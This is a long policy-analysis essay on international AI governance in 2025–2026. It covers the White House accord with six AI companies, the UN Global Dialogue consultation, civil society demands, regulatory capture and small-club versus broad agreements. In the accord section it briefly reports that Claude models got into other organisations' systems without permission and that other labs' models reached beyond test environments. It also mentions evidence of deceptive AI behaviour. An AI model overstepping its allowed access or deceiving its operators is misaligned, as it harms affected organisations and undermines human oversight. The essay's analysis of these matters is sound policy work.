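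The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards in place. They only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

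Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

This looks like good evidence for the narrow format, since one government and six companies agreed on auditors in a single meeting and on dates about two months later. But the companies had a strong reason to agree. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The G7 lunch in June, a small meeting without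 such pressure, produced nothing comparable.

The accord also has the limits of a very small group. Its six companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, or any company from China or Europe. The auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, so other governments have no obvious way to learn what they find.

### Voluntary promises and the laws that followed

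Critics of the narrow format reply that a promise among a few companies means little if nobody can enforce it. They have a good case. Besides the missing frameworks and the low scores, they can point to a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, cited in the November 2025 update to the Safety Report. The companies had done best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Protecting the weights matters more for catastrophic risk, because thieves who got hold of them could run the model without its safeguards. The British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked it in May 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough.

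But promises can also lead to law, as in two cases that Stelling and colleagues describe. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks have legal obligations, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework.

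| Agreement or law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Outside groups such as METR, unofficially | None |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, 2026 | Global and Indian AI companies | Publish findings on use; strengthen multilingual tests | Nobody formally | None |
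| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor each company hires, and its own board | None |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Send the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | The AI Office | One way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework and keep to it | The state | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

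The EU would have regulated these companies without the Seoul summit, because it began designing the AI Act in 2021. The summits gave it a model for part of the code, which Velasco and colleagues say built on commitments made there. California's lawmakers also had an easier task because the largest companies were already publishing the kind of document the law requires, so opponents could hardly argue that compliance was impossible. The Seoul commitments may therefore have done more good as a draft for legislators than as a promise. If so, the later laws, which elected legislatures passed, also supply some of the accountability that critics found missing at Bletchley and Seoul.

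These laws still depend heavily on what companies choose to write. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53, and a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" is hard to violate. A company that fears a fine has a reason to make its next framework vaguer. Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, although the law may not have been the reason. The fines are also small for companies of this size. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion, which is 30,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. The EU's approach is stronger here because the code sets criteria that a framework has to meet, so a company cannot comply just by promising very little and keeping its word.

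## What governments, civil society and the public ask for when they are included

The newcomers to the summits include governments, campaigners, academics and companies, and these groups do not all want the same things. Some evidence suggests that newcomers care less about severe risk. The two summits with the most participants produced the least on it, most developing countries are concerned with access, and the early projects of the Global South's safety research network also support this view. In 2026 the UN asked each group what it wanted.

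### The consultation before the UN dialogue

The UN spent six months collecting opinions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to IT-Online, organisations and individuals from every region sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and contributors asked the UN in more than 500 submissions to continue the process after July.

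The General Assembly had given the Dialogue seven themes, and the consultation form asked respondents to choose up to four. A joint submission by CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and the Global Network Initiative, reproduces the list:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- AI capacity-building
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability of governance approaches, meaning whether different countries' rules can work together
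- protection and promotion of human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The form asked people to choose up to four of seven themes, not to rank them, so the theme a group ranked first was presumably the one its members chose most often. This makes the split between governments and everyone else less stark than it sounds. A ministry could choose both capacity-building and safety, and if 90% of governments chose the first and 85% the second, capacity-building would still come first. Even a respondent who picked four themes at random would have a 57% chance of choosing any given one. IT-Online's report gives the order of the priorities without percentages, so the gap could be large or very small.

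The respondents were also volunteers. Anyone interested could answer the UN's open call, which IISD publicised in *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. People who answer a UN questionnaire on AI governance are likely to have strong opinions about it, and many of them work in the field. The rankings give summit planners useful evidence about organised groups that want to take part in global governance, but they don't measure public opinion.

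The preference for safety is probably not confined to Western organisations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other kind of participant. There were 1,500 submissions, and the two continents have only about 100 governments. Even if every one of those governments had replied, more than 600 submissions would have come from Asian and African organisations and individuals outside government. Some of them may have preferred capacity-building, as their governments did, but safety is unlikely to have come first in most non-government groups without considerable support from these two continents.

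### What respondents meant by safety

"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers much more than catastrophic risk. Someone worried about engineered pandemics or about a medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Tamil would choose the theme. The United Nations later combined it with interoperability in a single discussion for the Geneva meeting, which moved it further towards technical standards and compatible laws.

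Respondents understood the theme differently. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose safety along with interoperability, human rights and transparency. In its *CFG submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it asked for an intergovernmental group of experts to agree on common ways of auditing AI, covering its effects on people's thinking and work as well as on security. Such an audit could detect a dangerous model, but most of it would cover other subjects.

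António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the word "safety" broadly when he opened the Geneva meeting. In his speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he named safety as the first of four priorities. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as a safety advocate might. He then spent longer on children, proposing that companies test any AI system a child can reach, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. His other three priorities were human rights, capacity and the environmental footprint of data centres.

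The safety ranking therefore can't show how many respondents care about catastrophic risk. But it does show that most groups outside government want more attention to what can go wrong with AI, so they are more promising allies for safety advocates than the usual account of broad participation suggests.

### What governments asked for

Governments' statements in Geneva were closer to that usual account. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, found one recurring theme in the statements that could lead to commitments, which was universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it. It found very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan or Türkiye,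 while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law.

In an interview for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they might never catch up. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that some countries were still struggling with internet connections and basic public infrastructure. Guterres told the meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was a "rounding error" by comparison. A finance minister considering those figures might reasonably see lack of access to AI as a more certain danger than catastrophic harm from it.

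Like the newcomers, the United States had other priorities, although it had strongly supported Britain's focus on frontier risk in 2023. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser in Geneva spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU, by contrast, warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. On this evidence, a country's position at Bletchley does not reliably predict what it says now.

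Capacity-building can also help with safety. Singapore can run joint tests with Britain because it has people who know how to test a model, while a government without such people has to rely on what a company tells it. The co-chairs concluded in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that countries needed to build capacity and not just gain access. But the safety benefit depends a great deal on the kind of capacity a country gets. Cheap computing power for start-ups would not help a regulator recognise a dangerous system, and could add to the number of systems it has to watch.

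Some objections to the emphasis on access come from within the Global South. Aneja and Gupta, of Digital Futures Lab in India, criticise the UN for assuming that more AI is inherently desirable, and for placing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights in the programme. They think this obscures who benefits from the spread of a "brittle and risky technology". They also note that the Dialogue hardly discussed the use of AI in warfare or domestic surveillance, subjects that governments have obvious reasons to avoid. The disagreement over access and safety is therefore partly between governments and their own civil society, not only between rich and poor countries.

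The outcome followed the governments' preferences fairly closely. The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. Severe risk was not one of them, although safe and trustworthy AI had been one of the meeting's four themes. The protection of children, one of the two parts of Guterres's safety priority, became part of the agreement on human rights. The other part, common baselines for frontier systems, did not appear.

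This result is partly due to the method. The co-chairs were looking for points on which 163 delegations agreed, and protecting children is uncontroversial. In the Center on International Cooperation's analysis, Joris de Mooij says that the inclusivity that gives the UN its legitimacy makes agreement on substance harder. Drafters in Paris had the same problem. A summary of what all governments agree on can leave out subjects that matter a lot to many of them.

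Governments spoke more directly about frontier AI two months later, at the UN General Assembly in New York. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI, slowing its development so that safeguards can keep up, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a hub to make sure that no country missed out on AI's basic benefits.

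Pakistan's position is the most interesting for the summits because it includes both concerns. Its government was willing to support one of the most demanding ideas in the safety debate, provided that leading countries could not use it to keep others behind. Slowing the frontier could in principle help Pakistan catch up, but its government fears a limit that would permanently reserve the most capable systems for two countries. Safety advocates who want wide support for a slowdown will probably have to say what the other countries would get in return.

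Some governments may also give severe risk a low priority because they know little about it. Yoshua Bengio told UN News that he would like more governments to understand the possible paths of AI development. At a discussion Tanner and colleagues held after Geneva, participants said the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Ministers from countries such as Kenya and Chile signed detailed language on severe risk when the hosts in Seoul presented it to them.

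### What civil society groups asked for

The most detailed statement by civil society came after the meeting. Five coalitions, including the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum, published Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on 31 July. They wanted the co-chairs to call on governments to ban or suspend any AI that endangers human rights too severely to be allowed. They gave a list of examples, which they said was not exhaustive:

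- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI that enables lethal force
- AI that makes targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

The last item is one of the main dangers that ministers described in Seoul. The ministers promised work on thresholds and left it to companies to hold back dangerous models, while the coalitions want governments to ban such systems or suspend their development and use. This is one of the toughest demands on catastrophic risk, and most people would not expect it from digital rights and gender equality groups.

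The coalitions put that demand in their section on human rights, next to surveillance and social scoring, rather than under safety, because they regard international human rights law as the basis for deciding what governments should forbid. Their section on safe, secure and trustworthy AI mostly covers proof of where images and videos come from, sexual deepfakes and other gender-based violence, performance standards for AI in clinics and courts, and the effects of AI on welfare and farming. Anyone who searched only the safety section for concern about mass-casualty weapons would miss the demand.

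That is only one item in a long document that also covers mining, energy use, data about people who are offline, and visas for delegates. The coalitions have their own priorities. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), submitted two months earlier, asks the UN to adopt common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate diplomacy under which the countries that did most to cause a problem should do most to fix it. It also asks for protection for indigenous and traditional knowledge. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asks for financing and a roadmap for capacity-building, much as the governments did.

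The read-out also has little on the other half of catastrophic risk. The coalitions do not discuss systems that deceive their operators or escape human control. They do want people to keep meaningful oversight of AI, and they say the risk of harm rises significantly as AI assistants act across more applications and devices. But they want oversight mainly so that somebody is accountable when an AI system denies a person a benefit or a loan.

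Some respondents reject the focus on catastrophic risk outright. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (2026), Joanna Bryson, an academic who writes on AI ethics, asked the UN for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She wanted the Dialogue to prioritize human accountability for AI and human control over it, and to treat AI as a product whose makers are legally liable. If AI is a designed object, describing AI itself as the threat may draw attention away from the people who designed it.

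Bryson's objection is compatible with much of what safety advocates want. Liability gives developers a strong reason to stop their products from helping someone make a nerve agent, and her demand for human control would apply to an autonomous system that ignores its operators. The dispute is mostly about whether a future system could itself be a danger that ordinary product law could not address. Bengio told UN News that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and that science could not guarantee they would never cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users.

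Campaigners and safety advocates also want some of the same measures. The coalitions asked for a precautionary approach, incident reporting and common benchmarks that companies do not design themselves. Aneja and Gupta asked for mandatory disclosures by frontier companies and "enforceable red lines". In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the human rights group IHRB wanted the Dialogue to settle what leverage governments have when a major AI company refuses to take part or comply. Anyone disappointed by the missing safety frameworks after the Seoul summit has reason to ask the same question.

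### Do warnings of catastrophe distract the public?

Many critics of the Bletchley summit feared that talk of existential risk would distract people from harms that were already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that fear in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. Participants then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

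Participants who had just read headlines warning of catastrophe became more concerned about it, but they remained as concerned as others about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about existential ones. Hoes concluded, in a University of Zurich press release, that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

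The researchers do not seem to have been trying to please safety advocates. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes's announcement that people consistently prioritised current threats "over sci-fi doom". The post strongly criticises that phrase, but argues that any bias the phrase revealed would have worked against the researchers' result. More broadly, it argues that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others.

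The experiments have limits that matter for the summits. Participants read only a few headlines, and several years of news coverage could have a different effect. They all lived in two rich countries that were at Bletchley, so their answers are weak evidence of opinion in the countries that joined the summits later. More importantly, people may be able to worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a summit has a fixed number of hours and a minister can prepare for only so many topics. The result therefore does not refute Velasco's warning about leaders who spread their attention across several workstreams.

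Hoes and Gilardi also set out to test the critics' fear that attention to catastrophe pushes present harms aside. Safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that attention to jobs, bias and energy use has pushed catastrophe aside. The participants' strong concern about present harms makes the advocates' complaint plausible, because a leader who wants to please voters will talk about jobs first.

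Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, treat the same preference as a problem for campaigners. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how the danger relates to their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more reliably in response to nearby harms such as losing a job, damage to relationships and mental health problems.

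The two studies suggest that the public would not object to a summit about catastrophic risk but would be unlikely to demand one. Most people would first ask for something about work or children, as several governments have. A host who cares about severe risk can put it on the programme alongside these subjects without losing public support for any of them, but must still decide how much time each gets.

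### More states or more kinds of participant

The evidence suggests that adding states and adding non-state groups push an agenda in different directions. Including more states probably increases pressure for access, investment and capacity, because most of the states still outside the small meetings are poorer and have no frontier companies. Including more civil society groups and academics probably increases pressure for safety in the broad sense, rights and enforceable rules. The UN consultation is the best evidence for this difference, and the gap between the coalitions' read-out and the co-chairs' conclusions is consistent with it.

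The New Delhi summit also fits the view that only the new states had any real weight. Civil society had many panels there but little influence, and governments agreed a text about access, skills and growth. But India's own economic interests would have produced much the same text, so the summit doesn't prove that view.

Non-state groups range from companies, whose idea of safety may be a voluntary framework they write themselves, to campaigners who want a ban. Most of the other groups in the UN consultation ranked safety first, so presumably at least one did not, but IT-Online does not name it. A summit that broadened participation by adding forty technology companies would probably get a different agenda from one that added forty unions and universities.

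Non-state groups also cannot change an agenda unless governments let them. The five coalitions complained that opportunities to engage directly with governments in Geneva were limited, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They asked the UN to build stronger links between the Dialogue and the AI summit series. In its submission, the Global South Alliance had also listed the summits among the forums whose work it wanted the Dialogue to advance.

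## Whether narrow meetings strengthen the leading AI companies

The unions and rights groups that criticised Bletchley suspected the attending companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves. This would be entrenchment, in which rules or privileged access to governments protect today's leading companies from rivals or stricter control.

If narrow meetings protected the leading companies from rivals, they would do so through rules that burden newcomers more, such as requiring a licence to train large models. If getting a licence took ten lawyers and engineers a year of work, Google could easily spare them, but a start-up with thirty staff might give up. The suspicion had some basis, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing the most capable models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023.

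Companies would be protected from government control if governments accepted promises where they would otherwise have passed laws, or adopted rules that companies could meet without changing much. A company can want this protection without wanting licences, which would burden the leading companies too.

### Company places at the summits

Companies and industry groups had 40 of the 120 places on Britain's guest list for Bletchley. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. It counted 34 technology companies and classed 18 of them as larger, established firms.

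The UK government categorized participants loosely. It put EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with industry, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, with academia and civil society. It listed Google and Google DeepMind separately. Reclassifying a few organizations would not change the overall balance much, though, and companies were a large minority on the first day.

Companies made up a larger share of the next day's closed session on testing, which included ten companies, ten countries and the European Union. Two of the companies, Mistral and xAI, had started only that year, so the session was not limited to long-established firms.

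The guests at the leaders' plenary in Paris are harder to count, because the French hosts described them by category: business, civil society and international organisations. Most participants were elsewhere. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that the heads of state would meet behind closed doors while the crowds went to a start-up campus or side events. President Macron also planned a dinner for the leaders and a few prominent figures in AI.

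The preparations for Paris were more open. More than 700 people took part in five contact groups, according to IEU Monitoring (2025), and the working group on governance had more civil society organisations than companies.

India planned a separate session for company executives. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) describes a Leaders' Plenary for heads of state, ministers and international bodies, followed by a CEO Roundtable where senior executives and government leaders were to discuss investment, research collaboration, supply chains and the deployment of AI. The day's programme had no equivalent session for civil society, and the official figures for expected guests have no category for it.

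| Meeting and unit counted | Companies | Governments and international bodies | Academia and civil society | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley guest list, organisations | 40 | 34 | 46 | 33% |
| Bletchley session on testing, delegations | 10 | 11 | None listed | 48% |
| Paris working group on governance, organisations | 7 | 35 | 10 | 13% |
| New Delhi senior guests expected, people | About 500, including some philanthropists | Over 100 | 150 academics and researchers | About two-thirds |

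The rows count different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the largest summit did not have the smallest share of companies.

### How companies gain influence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules, or the officials who apply them, towards its own interests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry often obtains the regulation it wants. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption.

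Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 identified advocacy and nine identified information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Most of these worries are about companies escaping control. The interviews record informed opinion about one country, so they can't measure how much influence companies had at a summit.

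Influence over the agenda is the most important kind of influence companies could have on the summits, and the hardest to trace. The leading companies had been warning about frontier AI before the British government chose it as Bletchley's subject. But Yoshua Bengio and other academics with no frontier models to sell had been warning about it too, and it is hard to know whose warnings persuaded the government.

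The advantage companies get from information is easier to see. If a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives slightly better help with a dangerous pathogen than the last one did, officials who have never seen the result can't question whether "slightly" is the right word. Testing agreements reduce this problem by giving officials more information. Tanner and colleagues report that the American government's testing centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements also give the five companies regular contact with officials that smaller firms lack.

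Voluntary promises give companies influence over the wording. The Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. The three could therefore comply largely by continuing what they were doing, while other signatories had to start from nothing. This advantage was probably small, since the others had nearly nine months and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. A government that accepts a company's own framework as the standard also has less reason to write a tougher one. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue more broadly that companies use "AI safety" against regulatory oversight.

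### Protection from rivals

The Seoul promises applied only to the companies that signed them, so smaller rivals that had not signed could train and release models as before. The signatories also set their own thresholds instead of agreeing on a common limit that newcomers would have to meet.

The laws that followed also target the leading companies. California's SB 53 applies to large frontier developers, as does New York's RAISE Act of December 2025, which requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* puts the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for repeated violations at $3 million. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*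 (2026) describes. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory federal licensing, the kind of rule most likely to keep newcomers out.

Compliance costs can still favour large firms. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites research suggesting that they can reinforce concentration. A growing company that crosses the size threshold would have to pay for audits that Google can easily afford, though by then it would be a large company itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that opponents of AI regulation often argue that compliance costs are fatal to start-ups. Anyone who wants no rules, including a large company, can use that argument, but exempting small developers answers much of it.

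The market also remained open to competitors after Bletchley. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was not on the guest list and did not sign at Seoul, yet MLex wrote during the Paris summit that it had "shaken the global AI tech order". DeepSeek is outside the reach of American and British rules, so its success is weak evidence about whether such rules could hold back a rival in California. Inflection AI is a better test of how much attending helped a company, because it took part in the closed session at Bletchley. Less than five months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.

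A small meeting could also entrench the leaders if they used it to agree on limits that restrained competition. For example, five companies might promise to delay their next models for six months, which could be good for safety but would also relieve them of the pressure to race each other. Competition law discourages such agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories even from useful joint work on safety, and quotes Anthropic asking for clearer rules. If governments grant an exemption so that companies can coordinate, the critics' fear of a cartel will become much more reasonable.

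### Protection from control

Several leading companies opposed binding rules, which is not what one would expect if they had wanted regulation as a barrier to entry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The French government took up Mistral's reservations about parts of the EU's AI Act. Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs, according to *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, a French newsletter article by cafetech.

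This lobbying counts against the claim that companies used safety to shut out competitors. But it supports the other half of the charge, that companies seem to prefer commitments nobody can enforce, because they resist laws while signing promises.

That preference doesn't prove that the summits helped the companies get what they wanted. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed binding rules, and the Seoul promises probably made some of those rules easier to pass. The US federal government has stayed with voluntary measures, but the Trump administration had its own reasons for this, unrelated to the summits. It is hard to say whether the promises delayed any particular law, because there is no similar country that stayed out of the summits to compare with.

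### Whether a broader meeting reduces company power

Chief executives were at least as prominent at the broad summits as at the narrow ones. According to NDTV's *PM Modi, Macron, Sundar Pichai, Top Tech Bosses At India AI Impact* (2026), about 100 chief executives and founders came to New Delhi, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They spoke as guests whose presence gave the event prestige, and nobody had asked them in advance for a safety policy that outsiders could check.

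The AI for Good Global Commission is more clearly broad in some ways and narrow in others. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched it in July 2026. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as trying to connect the executives building advanced AI with political leaders.

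ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists the commission's 44 founding members. Of these, 27 (61%) are company executives, eight represent states, six represent international bodies, two represent foundations and one represents a trade association for mobile networks. No university is represented. The eight states include Rwanda, Togo, Namibia and Nigeria, none of which took part in Bletchley's closed session. The commission therefore includes a greater number of poorer countries than that session did, and also a larger share of executives.

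However, only six of the 27 executives come from companies that signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many of the others lead companies that mainly buy AI, such as Pfizer, FedEx and Vodafone. A drug company that relies on a model for its research may want stricter testing of that model than its developer does. The list is therefore good evidence that business has influence, but weaker evidence that the commission will protect frontier developers.

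The commission's work still matters to the companies. According to ITU's *About the Commission*, the members will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI development while enabling innovation. That is close to asking how much regulation there should be, and most of the members are executives. The commission can only issue calls to action, which do not bind governments.

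In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Network Initiative, asked for independent civil society and academic members on the commission itself. They also asked for an explanation of how its role differs from those of the UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel. They thanked the organisers of the dialogue for trying to include civil society, but complained that many other international AI processes ask for its comments only after others have set the priorities. The ITU later removed civil society from the list on its page of groups that the commission brought together, and announced that new commissioners would join to widen the range of perspectives.

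The UN had chosen the 40 members of its Scientific Panel differently. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, they were selected from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review, in which the ITU itself took part, and the General Assembly appointed them to serve in a personal capacity. An open call would not suit every meeting, since a summit needs people who can commit a company or a government. But it could suit the commission, whose members mostly advise, as the panel's do.

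Broad meetings also bring in other groups with interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and universities, and that these groups might also try to capture a regulator. Their presence could check the AI companies, but the outcome might still not serve the public.

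### Control of the agenda

The companies' power seems to depend more on who controls the agenda than on the size of the meeting. At Seoul and in the White House accord, governments pressed companies for safety promises at small meetings and got them. At Paris, the French government, which had already taken up Mistral's objections to regulation, chose a programme that favoured investment, and the civil society organisations in the working groups could not reverse that choice. Size has some effect, since a company gets a better hearing among 21 delegations than among a thousand guests, but it matters less than whether the host has its own demands and independent information to check the companies' answers.

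Switzerland has tried to keep sponsors from influencing the agenda of the Geneva summit. In June 2025 the Swiss communications office, BAKOM, expected outside contributions and sponsorship to help pay for the summit. The government now puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that sponsors' money "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes."

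The rule addresses the right problem, and the government had set the summit's two priorities before it announced any sponsors. The rule would be easier to trust if the organisers also published each sponsor's name, its contribution and its meetings with officials. But it covers only money, and a host that wants famous chief executives to attend may drop a session they would dislike, even if they have contributed nothing.

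## Whether a small group of states can make an agreement that works

Supporters of small meetings believe that a few well-chosen governments could agree on stricter rules for frontier AI than a hundred could. They may be right, but strict rules do little good if most of the dangerous activity happens in countries that have not accepted them. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mainly in trade and environmental policy, by comparing an agreement's depth (how much its members must do) with its breadth (how many states join).

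### The case for starting small

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that large organisations which begin with a few members tend to become deeper than those which begin with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example before criticising it. Eleven states pollute the same body of water, and each prefers a different limit. If all eleven join a treaty and vote on a single limit, the sixth-strictest state gets its way, because its preference is in the middle and beats any alternative in a majority vote. If only the five strictest states join, the third-strictest is in the middle and the limit is much stricter. The founders can admit other states later, as those states become willing to accept the limit.

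David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case about climate change. *Should countries club together to tackle climate change?* (Victor, 2015) distinguishes enthusiastic countries from reluctant ones, which don't want to spend their own resources on cutting emissions and already produce more than half of the world's emissions. Victor suggests groups of about five to twelve members, with fewer members for more complicated subjects. Each group would create benefits that outsiders could not fully share, such as low tariffs on clean energy equipment, and the enthusiastic members would use them to bring in reluctant countries. Victor wanted these groups to grow and to work alongside the UN talks, since every country has to take part eventually.

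Victor's main complaint about the UN climate talks was that they required every country's consent. In *Scaling down climate action*, a review of Victor's work, Payne writes that unanimity among 193 countries practically guarantees the "lowest bid of its least ambitious member".

### An illustrative example

An invented example shows when a small group can agree on a stricter rule than a large one. Ten states are negotiating over a risky activity, and each has a strictest rule it would accept, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban). Their limits are 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all ten must consent to a single rule, the rule will be 1, because the last state refuses anything stricter. If the first four negotiate alone, they can agree on 7.

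However, their rule covers only their own share of the activity, so a rough measure of its effect is its strictness multiplied by that share. If the four states hold 90% of the activity, the effect is 6.3. If they hold 60%, it is 4.2, which is still far better than 1.

The four could instead offer money or technology to the states that want weaker rules. Suppose these payments bring all ten states to 5. Six of them would accept 5 anyway, so the payments only have to persuade the remaining four. The effect is 5, wherever the activity takes place. This is more than the small group achieves if its members hold less than about 71% of the activity, because 71% of 7 is about 5. The measure doesn't include the cost of the payments, which could be large.

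On these numbers, a small group of states that accounts for nearly all the activity should go ahead without waiting for others, and a group that accounts for a little over half of it should pay others to join.

### Different duties for different states

Gilligan thinks the supposed trade-off between breadth and depth comes mostly from assuming that all members must accept the same rule. If a treaty can give each state its own duties, a reluctant state can join without weakening anyone else's. A state that wants to keep polluting gains nothing when its neighbours pollute more, so the others have no reason to relax their own limits to please it.

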